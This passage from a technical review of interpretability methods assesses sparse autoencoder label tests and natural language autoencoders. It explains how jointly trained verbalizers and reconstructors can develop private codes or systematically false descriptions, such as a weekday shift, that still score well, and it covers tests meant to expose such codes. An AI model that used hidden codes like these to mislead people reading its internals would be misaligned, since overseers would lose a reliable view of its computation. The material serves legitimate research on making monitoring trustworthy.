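| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The Soft-Frozen Decoder's labels had an average accuracy of 0.88, close to the fully trained version's 0.90. For each feature, this test used 50 texts that activated it and 50 random texts that didn't, so it also favoured broad labels.

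Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random versions match fully trained autoencoders, but this conclusion depends on picking the best random version for each measure. The Soft-Frozen Decoder did best on editing and the Frozen Decoder on the concept test. Across 30 comparisons on two language models, the fully trained version was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at the concept test in 21 and at editing in 20, though its advantage was sometimes small.

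The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than its name suggests. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√2304 ≈ 0.02 to any given feature. The limit of 0.8 leaves room for a new component of up to:

√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6

Training could therefore raise the similarity from about 0.02 to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a direction has almost no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given feature, but a partial match might be enough to score well on these tests. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the largest possible component to 0.31. With this limit, the editing score fell to 0.68, still close to the fully trained autoencoder's 0.72.

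The Frozen Encoder is the most relevant control for labels, because a label describes when a feature is active, and both decoder versions could still learn this through their encoders. With the Frozen Encoder, only about 30% of features had label scores above 0.7. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against relying on reconstruction or editing scores than against relying on label scores. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current tests rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

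Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* also casts doubt on the tests. Chanin examined SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures (neither is in the table) and that the others were noisier than researchers had assumed.

### Scoring features without written labels

A low label score can mean that the feature has no clear meaning or that the language model wrote a bad label. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, avoid this ambiguity by leaving out the label. They show a person or a language model five texts, four that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and ask which is the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

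Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 features. They were right 64% of the time on average, and 78% when the texts came from the tenth of examples with the strongest activity. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on about one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs, so a language model can do much of this work.

They also developed a faster method that uses a small model to measure whether the active texts resemble one another more than they resemble inactive ones. Its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.78. Among tests that use labels, fuzzing correlated with the human scores at 0.77 and detection at 0.48.

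These methods remove errors in the label, but they still need a null control. A feature that responds only to "record" would make the odd one out easy to find even if the network had learned nothing. Paulo and Belrose tested only trained models, so their results don't show whether their scores would distinguish trained networks from random ones.

Neither method measures what a feature does to the model's output. EleutherAI describes a feature that was active on a mixture of function words and punctuation, with no obvious pattern, but made words such as "she" and "her" more likely to come next. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared label scores with how well people could steer a model's output by strengthening individual features. Across 90 autoencoders, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was about 0.30, so the two measures agreed on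 which autoencoder was better in about 65% of pairs. When the researchers selected the features that most affected the model's next word, the correlation fell to about zero.

### What passing or failing a null control proves

If a label score fails the null control, a high score is little evidence that the feature reflects something the network learned. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of a trained network's features and 50% of a random network's have label scores above 0.9. Someone tosses a coin to choose one of the networks and picks a feature from it at random. If its label scores above 0.9, the chance that it came from the trained network is:

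0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 55%

This is barely above the original 50%. If only 10% of the random network's features scored that high, the chance would be 0.6/0.7, or about 86%.

A failure doesn't prove that the labels are false, since "the word record" can correctly describe when a feature is active even in a random network. It also doesn't prove that the autoencoder found nothing of interest in the trained network, and Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim this. The average score may be too crude to show the difference between the trained and random networks.

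If labels score better on a trained network than on a random one, the score must depend on something that differs between the two networks, but any particular label could still be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network a low bar, because several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour can all fit a trained network well.

The choice of control also determines what a higher score on the trained network means. If the control is a network in which every weight is random, the higher score could show only that the trained network has useful embeddings. In one version, Heap and colleagues kept the trained embeddings and randomised the other weights, which tests whether the later layers add anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also proposes comparisons with partly trained networks and with networks in which only one block of layers is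 random.

None of these controls would reveal that "the word stop" is too broad a label. To detect this, an auditor needs texts in which "stop" follows other words.

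## Descriptions of activations that are nonsensical or biased and still pass their test

Descriptions of whole activations can score well without being informative, just as feature labels can. Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA) in May 2026. In an NLA, a description passes the test if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it, even if nearly every statement in the description is false.

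### From activation to text and back

An NLA starts from three copies of one language model. The target model stays unchanged and supplies the activations. Training turns the second copy into the verbalizer and the third into the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the following steps:

1. The target model reads a text. Software records the activation h at one word and one layer, and scales it to length 1. For the main Claude models in the study, this layer was two-thirds of the way through the network.
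2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. At one position in the prompt, the activation replaces the numbers that would normally represent a word. The verbalizer then writes a description z.
3. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h, reads the description inside another fixed prompt. A learned linear formula turns its activation at the last word into an estimate of h.

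Writing AV for the verbalizer and AR for the reconstructor, the loss is the average squared distance between the original activation and the estimate:

L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖², where z is written by AV from h

The size of this number is hard to interpret without a baseline. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the loss with the error of a system that ignores the text and always returns the average activation h̄:

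FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

If the loss is 0.15 and the variance in the denominator is 0.50, FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. A perfect reconstruction gives 1, and always returning the average gives 0. The formula compares lists of numbers, so it doesn't measure whether the description is true.

### How the two models learn

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give both models a warm start. They cut off passages at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 which features a language model would use to predict what comes next. One passage about a purge at the Korean court broke off at "Annals of the Jos", and Claude noted in its summary that the name of the Joseon dynasty still had to be completed.

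The verbalizer learns to produce Claude's summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. FVE is typically about 0.3 to 0.4 after this stage.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, which no longer uses Claude's summaries. For the openly available models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and descriptions with smaller reconstruction errors get higher rewards. If three descriptions have errors of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, training makes the first more likely and the third less likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from the new descriptions.

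A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting away from its starting style. Leaving out a logarithm that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues apply to the error, training maximises:

−‖h − AR(z)‖² − β × drift

Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the verbalizer's current next-word probabilities and those it had after the warm start. The penalty on drift, weighted by β, helps keep the descriptions readable, but it also keeps the verbalizer close to its state after the warm start, whether or not the statements it learned during the warm start were true.

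The NLAs in the study reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. FVE rose roughly logarithmically with training steps, so each doubling added about the same amount. For Gemma 3 27B, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

### Why a false description can pass

Suppose a verbalizer names every weekday one day late, writing "Tuesday" when the activation represents Monday. A reconstructor that has learned this shift turns "Tuesday" back into the activation for Monday. The pair gets the same FVE as one that names the weekdays correctly.

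Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a general version of this. Let σ be any rule that exchanges texts for other texts without ever turning two different texts into the same one. If the verbalizer applies the rule and the reconstructor reverses it, the two changes cancel out:

AR(σ⁻¹(σ(AV(h)))) = AR(AV(h))

Every reconstruction score therefore stays the same. A second proof shows that a reader recovers the right information only by interpreting the words as the pair uses them. Someone who knew about the weekday shift could still work out the correct day, but anyone who read the description literally would get it wrong.

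Denamganaï attributes the problem to a difference between the game played in training and the one a model's overseer faces. In training, the listener has to reconstruct one activation and never has to choose between competing descriptions of it. An overseer has to tell a true description from a similar false one. Training doesn't reward the verbalizer for writing descriptions that rule out the false one.

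The proofs show that a high reconstruction score doesn't guarantee a true description, but they don't show whether the two tend to go together in the NLAs that training produces. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that they do. In five tests where they could anticipate some of the information in the activation, the descriptions generally recovered more of it as FVE rose. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test for Claude Opus 4.6.

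### Starting from biased statements

The warm start is an obvious way for bias to enter. To limit it, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used mostly ordinary text, because conversations would prompt Claude to guess at the thoughts of an AI assistant. They did not carefully study the effect of this choice.

Zhang and Turner, whose results Denamganaï cites, tested how much the warm start matters. They trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, using Anthropic's published code and a fifth of the usual number of documents. Between runs, they changed only the statements Claude wrote for the warm start.

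In the first run, every statement included the same added sentence: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably repeated it. Reinforcement learning removed it within the first 100 of about 780 steps. In the second run, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the statements themselves, for example by comparing a list to the city's merchant networks. Carthage appeared in 9% of descriptions after 100 steps and in 0.6% after 200.

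These results are reassuring about one kind of bias, remarks that are the same for every activation. Descriptions had a limit of 150 tokens (words or word fragments), and such a remark takes up space without helping the reconstructor. But a false statement that varies with the activation can help the reconstructor, so training is less likely to remove it.

### Starting from false statements

In the third run, Zhang and Turner asked Claude to identify the relevant features of each text and then write something related but entirely false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. Claude didn't manage to make everything false, and it almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly.

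The reconstructor initially reached an FVE of only 0.33 from Claude's false statements, compared with 0.61 from normal ones. Reinforcement learning then closed most of the gap.

| Warm start | Final FVE | Plausible statements after warm start | Plausible statements at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's normal guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false statements | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

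With the false start, 99.3% of the final statements were implausible, yet FVE was only 0.02 lower. Even with the normal start, the share of plausible statements fell by almost two-thirds while reconstruction improved.

Zhang and Turner call a statement plausible if it is true of the text the target model was reading, whether or not it would convince anyone. A plausible statement could still misdescribe the model's computation, and they had no way to check whether it did.

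Claude Opus 4.8 rated the plausibility of descriptions for 1,000 texts that were not used in training. It read each text with its description, split the description into claims, and scored each claim from 0 (false) to 1 (true), with lenient partial credit. It gave nonsensical claims 0 and skipped those it could not judge. Because of the partial credit, a rate of 7.6% doesn't necessarily mean that 7.6% of the claims were completely true. The rates also depend on one language model's judgement, but a few misjudged claims could not explain the difference between 7.6% and 0.7%.

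The results may not carry over to larger models. Zhang and Turner point out that Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 made far more true statements than either of theirs, even though its FVE was lower, at 0.61. This comparison shows that FVE is a poor way to rank NLAs by accuracy, but it can't show that better reconstruction makes descriptions less accurate, because the models and amounts of training also differed.

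Zhang and Turner suggest two ways that false descriptions could support good reconstructions. The first is that a few true details provide most of the information the reconstructor needs. Descriptions usually end with a passage about the last word of the text, and Claude got this passage right even when told to write falsehoods. When Zhang and Turner trained an NLA on that passage alone, it reached an FVE of 0.67. The second is that the false statements vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to use, as in the weekday example. The FVE of 0.67 supports the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

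A quick follow-up experiment replaced Claude's guesses with quotations of the last 64 tokens of each text. After reinforcement learning, FVE was 0.67, the same as for a new NLA with a normal start, but the verbalizer wrote imitations of the original texts. For a passage from Aristophanes on learning from one's enemies, it produced a solemn discussion of friendship that ended by repeating the passage's last phrase. The same reconstruction score can therefore come from a list of supposed thoughts or from an imitation of the text, and only the list looks like an account of what the model was thinking.

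If many descriptions reconstruct an activation equally well, developers may be able to choose a truthful one with little loss in reconstruction quality. *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* reports that adding a fact-checking reward made the names in descriptions more truthful while preserving the information needed for reconstruction. The experiment covered one model, and the reward checked only for exact matches with the text.

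### Expectations that override the activation

The describing model's own expectations also bias its descriptions. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of these expectations on Patchscopes, an earlier method in which a language model describes an activation without special training.

In the main example, a model reads that a piece of broccoli is purple. Software copies the model's activation at the word "broccoli" and inserts it in place of x in a new prompt, "The color of x is green or purple?" The faithful answer is "purple", but the model answers "green", broccoli's usual color.

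For the colour questions, Gong and colleagues found the two colours that appeared most often with the name of each everyday object in a large collection of text. The first prompt always gave the object the less common colour. They asked each question with the colours in both orders, so that a preference for the first option would not affect the result. They also wrote questions about gender, culture and age, such as whether someone in a given occupation is young or old.

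In tests of four models, answers matched the colour in the first prompt less often when the model had a strong colour preference for the object than when it had none. The drop was 18.84% on average and ranged from 11.84% to 28.47%.

Their remedy, BALOR, estimates the model's expectations and subtracts them. It asks the question once with the activation (T) and once with the ordinary word "broccoli" (T*). Before choosing a word, a language model gives each candidate y a score l(y), called a logit. BALOR combines the two sets of scores:

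(1 + α) l(y | T) − α l(y | T*)

Suppose that with the activation, "green" scores 2.0 and "purple" 1.5, so the model answers "green". With the ordinary word, "green" scores 3.0 and "purple" 0.5. The activation has moved the scores towards purple, but not far enough to change the answer. With α = 1, the new scores are:

green: 2 × 2.0 − 3.0 = 1.0

purple: 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.5

The answer is now "purple". The table gives the share of answers that matched the first prompt, using the more stable of two versions of BALOR.

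| Model | Colour, original | Colour, BALOR | Gender, original | Gender, BALOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37% | 49% | 24% | 46% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39% | 72% | 3% | 60% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23% | 56% | 0% | 54% |
| Qwen3 4B | 48% | 73% | 35% | 76% |

All four models originally scored below the 50% expected from guessing between the two options, on both kinds of question. BALOR improved every score, but the correct answer was always the one the model didn't expect, so a method that always rejected the expected answer would have scored 100%. To show that BALOR reads the activation, the test would also need cases where the expected answer is correct, such as green broccoli.

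Unlike Patchscopes, an NLA trains its verbalizer on activations, which could teach it to rely on them more. But the verbalizer is also a full language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

### Looking for hidden codes

The verbalizer and reconstructor are trained together, so they could develop a private code, as the selector and predictor did with commas in the beer reviews. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewriting descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. If the wording or order of the points carried hidden information, rewriting should destroy it and FVE should fall sharply.

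Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points, and translating them into French each lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of a hidden code, though they think one would probably emerge with enough further training.

Shortening each description to two or three sentences lowered FVE substantially, as did removing contradictory claims to make it coherent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute the drops to lost information, which is a natural explanation for the shortened descriptions. But two contradictory claims can't both be true, so in the second case the reconstructor may have been relying on some false ones.

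Paraphrasing and translation preserve meaning, so these checks can't detect a code in which the meaning itself is wrong. If the verbalizer writes "Tuesday" for Monday, the French translation is "mardi", and a reconstructor that can process French can still shift it back to Monday. Passing the checks is good evidence against codes based on wording or order, but little evidence against systematically false statements.

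A new reconstructor that has not trained with the verbalizer is a better test, for the same reason that EVAL-X could expose codes in selected excerpts. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto used this test on small artificial systems. Each text came from a template with blanks filled in, so Dingeto knew which statements about it were true. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and its original reconstructor developed codes in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. One code used a blank that the target model had not yet read, so the activation could not have contained what filled it.

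Dingeto measured how often changing a statement made the reconstruction worse. For the blanks that carried codes, this happened 53 to 89% of the time with the original reconstructor but only 8 to 23% with an independent one. Changing true statements still made the reconstruction worse with both, so the difference was not simply due to the independent reconstructor being less accurate. The false statements helped reconstruction only for the pair that had trained together.

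Results for larger NLAs are mixed. Denamganaï took the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B, gave each reconstructor the other verbalizer's descriptions, and tested whether it could tell true accounts of a conversation from false ones. On Qwen's descriptions, Gemma's reconstructor did no worse than Qwen's own. On Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's reconstructor did better than Qwen's in one version of the task, which suggests that Gemma's verbalizer and reconstructor shared some private conventions. The test could miss conventions that both NLAs learned from a similar warm start.

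### Identifying a state without describing what it does

A description could pass all these checks and still be a poor explanation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld distinguish a description's identifying clause, which picks out the state the model is in, from its characterising clause, which describes what that state does.

In one example, a description says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim. If so, the score would stay the same if the second claim were deleted, or replaced with a false one that had no effect on the reconstruction, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class. If the second claim does affect the reconstruction, it can raise the score by bringing the reconstruction closer to the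 activation, but a false claim could do that too.

Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had played no part in the answer, replacing it should not have changed the answer this way. Researchers cannot use a reconstruction score in a comparable way to refute a claim about what an internal state does.

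Denamganaï's main experiment offers some support for the distinction, although it concerns claims about conversations, not about what a state does. A language model wrote short true accounts of topics or actions in 96 conversations with Qwen and 93 with Gemma. It then changed one or two claims in each account to make up to eight false versions. Readers tried to rank the true account above the false ones.

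Some rivals can look wrong even to a reader without useful evidence. Denamganaï therefore measured a floor by giving each reader evidence from a different conversation, and reported how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the right evidence covered:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

A language model that read the NLA's descriptions of Qwen's activations gained roughly 12% of the possible improvement over the floor. For example, a rise from a floor of 0.56 to 0.615 is a gain of 0.055/0.44, or about 12%. The gain was about 25% for Gemma's activations, and 92 to 100% when the same reader received the conversation itself.

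The descriptions were much more useful for identifying the conversation. When the alternatives were accounts of other conversations, readers of Qwen's descriptions or activations gained 58 to 74%. The descriptions therefore had enough information for readers to recognise a conversation, but often not enough to reject a false claim about it. The descriptions weren't necessarily false, since one that leaves out the disputed detail can't help a reader choose. The activation came from a single position near the end of the conversation and may also have lacked some details.

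Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' best reply to the argument is that the wording of a description can predict what the model will do. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended with "had to grab it". Before the model wrote the second line, the NLA's description said that it would probably end with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words such as "carrots", which became "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

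Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

They then added a multiple of Δ to the model's activation at the end of the first line. When the multiple was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended with "mouse" or "house" instead. The method worked about half the time, and some of the other endings were odd.

The couplet result is also evidence against a code like the weekday shift, at least for these words. Suppose a verbalizer writes "Tuesday" for Monday, and an auditor changes the word to "Friday". The reconstructor would produce the activation for Thursday, and the model would be more likely to mention Thursday. In the couplet, changing the description to "mouse" made the model write about a mouse, as we would expect if the word had its ordinary meaning. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the change might only make the word "mouse" more likely,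 without altering a plan for the rhyme.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words affected the model, but argue that the evidence came from changing the activation and observing the output, and that a misleading word for the same state would have earned the same reconstruction score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take a similar position, recommending that researchers use NLAs to generate hypotheses and then check them by other means. In one case, descriptions of activations from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 kept mentioning Russian before the model answered an English prompt in Russian. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

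The dispute matters most for the many descriptions that nobody has checked in this way. Šekrst and Geld propose separate lists for identifying and characterising clauses, with each characterising clause marked as a hypothesis until it passes a test. An auditor could edit the clause and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score is not evidence for the clause. If it changes, the auditor can add the difference to the model's activation and see whether the model behaves as the clause predicts. But a negative result would be hard to interpret, because the method worked only about half the time even for a simple rhyme.

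## Checking activation descriptions claim by claim

A description of an activation usually makes some claims about the text the model was reading, and researchers can check those one at a time, even though nobody can look up what the activation itself means. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, give an example from an NLA for a Qwen model. According to the text, the singer Jonn Hart uses a stage name and his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The verbalizer gave his full name as Kristopher Ellis, then his last name as Scott Gellell, then his full name as Tracy Ellzell.

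All three names are wrong, and they contradict one another. But the verbalizer correctly indicated that the text gave someone's real name, and two of the invented surnames end like the correct one.

### Counting unsupported claims

To measure how common such inventions are, Lek and colleagues give a language model both the text and the description. This judge splits the description into separate claims and gives each a verdict:

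- **Supported:** the text states or implies the claim.
- **Contradicted:** the text is incompatible with the claim.
- **Unsupported:** the text does neither.

For the first two verdicts, the judge must quote the relevant passage. The assertion risk is the share of claims that are unsupported or contradicted. If a description contains 2 supported, 5 unsupported and 1 contradicted claim, its assertion risk is:

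(5 + 1) / (2 + 5 + 1) = 75%

Claims in the unsupported 75% may still be true. If the verbalizer wrote that the passage about Hart came from a music website, the claim would be unsupported even if it were true. In the example, the text rules out only one of the eight claims.

The result also depends on how finely the judge splits the description. Splitting the contradicted claim in two would raise the assertion risk to 7/9, or 78%. Lek and colleagues therefore also measure coverage, the share of the description's tokens that belong to unsupported or contradicted claims. Splitting the claim would not change its coverage.

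### Which claims tend to be true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that could help readers identify the true claims. They ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, and Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted and checked the claims reliably but not perfectly.

Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, a claim about the theme might be that the text concerns the Joseon dynasty, and a claim about a detail might be that the text contains a particular quotation. False claims were usually still related to the text. In one case, the verbalizer's output included a historical source that would have suited the passage but didn't appear in it.

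Repeated claims were also more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions at each of the last ten tokens of a text and counted how often each claim in the final description appeared in the earlier ones. Counting repeats helps filter out random inventions, such as a new name for Hart each time, but it can't catch a consistent mistake, such as naming every weekday one day late.

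Finally, they deleted single claims and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. On average, deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting one related to the text raised the error more than deleting an unrelated one, so a claim that names the wrong king from the right dynasty may still help the reconstructor. The results for individual texts were noisy, so the effect of one deletion is only weak evidence about whether that claim is true.

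### Useful descriptions with mostly unsupported claims

Lek and colleagues also measured how useful and how well written the descriptions were. The same language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, made all three judgements, each from different material. To judge the writing, it received only the description and counted defects such as unclear wording, contradictions and repetition. To judge usefulness, it received the description and a multiple-choice question, but not the text.

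Some questions were about properties of the text, such as its topic, its tense or whether it mentioned a certain name. Others asked which of ten passages came next, or whether the target model would answer a user, refuse or ask for clarification. The table gives results for the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. The figures for predicting the model's response are F1 scores averaged over the three possible responses.

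| Target model | Properties of the text | Next passage | Model's response | Assertion risk | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 82.7% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.4% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 84.1% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 65.1% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

The judge almost always found the next passage, although at least three-quarters of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. Denamganaï explains that a reader can choose correctly despite false claims, as long as the true claims separate the right answer from the others. A description that gets Hart's name wrong three times could still help a reader recognise the next passage if the other nine passages are about different subjects.

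Lek and colleagues therefore added a harder test with pairs of similar texts. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" give opposite answers to the question of who lent the book. The judge answers once with the right description and once with the description of the other text. The separation compares the probabilities it gives the correct answer:

separation = ln [p(correct | right description) / p(correct | other description)]

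If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4, the separation is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A description that said only that someone had lent a book would give a separation of zero. During training, the separation rose from about 0.6–1.1 nats to 1.2–2.4 nats, so the descriptions became more specific.

Most of this rise came from the wrong description becoming more misleading. The benefit of the right description over no description rose only from 0.19–0.29 nats to 0.31–0.49 nats. The maximum benefit is 0.69 nats, since the judge starts with a 50% chance of choosing the correct answer.

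### Whether confabulation grows with reconstruction

To find out how training affects the claims, Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs with Anthropic's method on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus v1.5 8B. They combined assertion risk R and writing defects per description D into an index, dividing each by its value after the warm start:

index = ½ (R/R₀ + D/D₀)

The index rose as reconstruction improved. Its correlation with FVE, the reconstruction score, was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

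These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate, whether or not one causes the other. The index also reflects writing defects more than confabulation. Assertion risk rose by at most 11 percentage points and ended near 80%, so R/R₀ was no more than about 1.2. Writing defects roughly doubled or tripled, rising by 0.7 to 1.0 per description to end near 1.5.

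Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. They studied Claude models, which are probably much larger than the three open ones. They also counted only verifiably false claims, whereas assertion risk includes claims the text neither supports nor rules out. The two studies used different judges, and different language models wrote the summaries for the warm start.

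Writing quality declined in both studies. The Carthage experiments also fit Lek and colleagues' result, because the share of plausible statements fell during training on one of the same small models. To tell which difference matters, researchers would need to apply both measures to the same NLAs.

### Rewarding a description for ruling out alternatives

Lek and colleagues argue that the reconstruction score can also be unaffected by true information. Suppose an activation is a pair of numbers, equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), which we can picture as arrows pointing right, left, up and down. The description "horizontal" is true of the arrow pointing right and rules out two of the four arrows.

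The reconstructor has to give a single arrow of length 1. If it has no description and guesses "right", its squared distances from the four possibilities are 0, 4, 2 and 2, an average of 2. With the description "horizontal", only right and left remain. The distances are 0 and 4, and the average is still 2. No other guess does better, because the lowest possible average error depends only on the mean μ of the remaining activations:

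lowest error = 2 − 2‖μ‖

Right and left cancel out, so μ is zero, and the verbalizer gets no reward for the true description.

Their remedy, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation:

x = ah + bε, with a² + b² = 1

Here h is the activation, ε is random noise, and a and b set their strengths. The reconstructor has to remove the noise with help from the description. Suppose the true arrow points right, the noise is 0.6 times as strong as the signal, and the noisy copy is a × (0.55, 0.5). This copy is almost equally close to right and up, which have probabilities of about 51% and 44%. The description "horizontal" rules out up and raises the probability of right to more than 95%. The squared error of the best estimate falls from about 0.44 to 0.01.

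The verbalizer's reward depends on how accurately the reconstructor predicts the noise at many noise levels. In the example, "horizontal" raises the expected reward by about ln 2, which corresponds to halving the number of possibilities.

Lek and colleagues compared Flow-NLA with their own NLAs trained by the standard method.

| Target model | Method | Properties of the text | Model's response | Assertion risk | Writing defects |
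|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 79.7% | 74.9% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 72.9% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Standard | 84.2% | 82.4% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 84.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | Standard | 77.5% | 73.6% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 69.6% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA lowered assertion risk by 9 to 17 percentage points with little overall loss of usefulness, but 61 to 73% of the claims were still unsupported or contradicted. The new reward doesn't compare claims with the text either. It mainly prevented the rise in assertion risk that standard training causes after the warm start.

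Some of the improvement may have other causes. Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and Lek and colleagues' standard version used the same kind of reward but had assertion risks of 92.6% and 83.7%, so other training choices can make a difference of about 9 points.

### Changing one claim at a time

Assertion risk measures whether claims are true of the text, but not whether the reconstruction depends on them. For *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto tested this by changing one claim in a description to a false alternative and leaving the rest as it was. The test measures reconstruction quality r from the cosine similarity between the original activation h and its reconstruction ĥ:

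r = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

The floor is the average similarity between reconstructions and unrelated activations, so r is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match. Dingeto calls a claim "grounded" if changing it lowers r by more than a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, for example, a name is grounded if changing it lowers r from 0.84 to 0.76.

The test requires careful editing. One language model that Dingeto tried made valid edits only 68.4% of the time. It often rewrote the surrounding words too, which inflated the share of claims that appeared grounded about sevenfold. Dingeto instead used another model, whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

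The main test covered 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The descriptions had an average r of 0.84, but only 2.1% of the claims, about 32, were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. The share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

These figures are lower bounds, because the reconstruction score isn't very sensitive. In a control with topics the activations were known to encode, the score recovered the right topic only 28% of the time. Changing one claim can also miss a fact the description states twice, just as removing one record of late payments didn't change the loan decision while another record remained.

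Further tests suggest that the score depends mainly on the general subject. Paraphrasing the descriptions preserved 89% of r, and shuffling the words preserved 37%. Hiding the content words, such as nouns and verbs, left only 4%.

Many of the details may not have been available to the verbalizer. Dingeto trained probes, simple classifiers that read information directly from activations. After correction for guessing, their accuracy was about 6% for specific facts and 18% for the general subject. Reading a later layer might help a little. For 316 false claims, Dingeto checked whether the model's own output step ranked the correct word in its top 50. It did so for 0.6% of the claims at the layer the NLA reads and 10.1% at a layer near the end.

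### Codes made of false words

A grounded claim can still be false. Dingeto found examples in the private codes of small artificial systems. These codes consist of readable claims, unlike the comma code in the beer reviews.

In one example, the target model reads a story about Mia, who is in a forest with a compass. The activation comes from a point before the story mentions what she does next or what she finds. The table compares an NLA for an ordinary target model with an NLA for a model that Dingeto trained using a method called RECAP.

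| Part of the story | Truth | Ordinary model: claim | Drop in r when changed | RECAP model: claim | Drop in r when changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 | Mia | 0.33 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 | forest | 0.32 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 | compass | 0.33 |
| Later activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 | juggle | 0.00 |
| Later discovery | bead | shell | 0.00 | acorn | 0.00 |

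For the ordinary model, the description reached an r of 0.94. The reconstruction depended on the false claims "market", "mirror" and "paint", and hardly at all on the one true claim. With the RECAP model, the reconstruction depended on exactly the three facts in the text the target model had already processed, and the correct guess about juggling had no effect.
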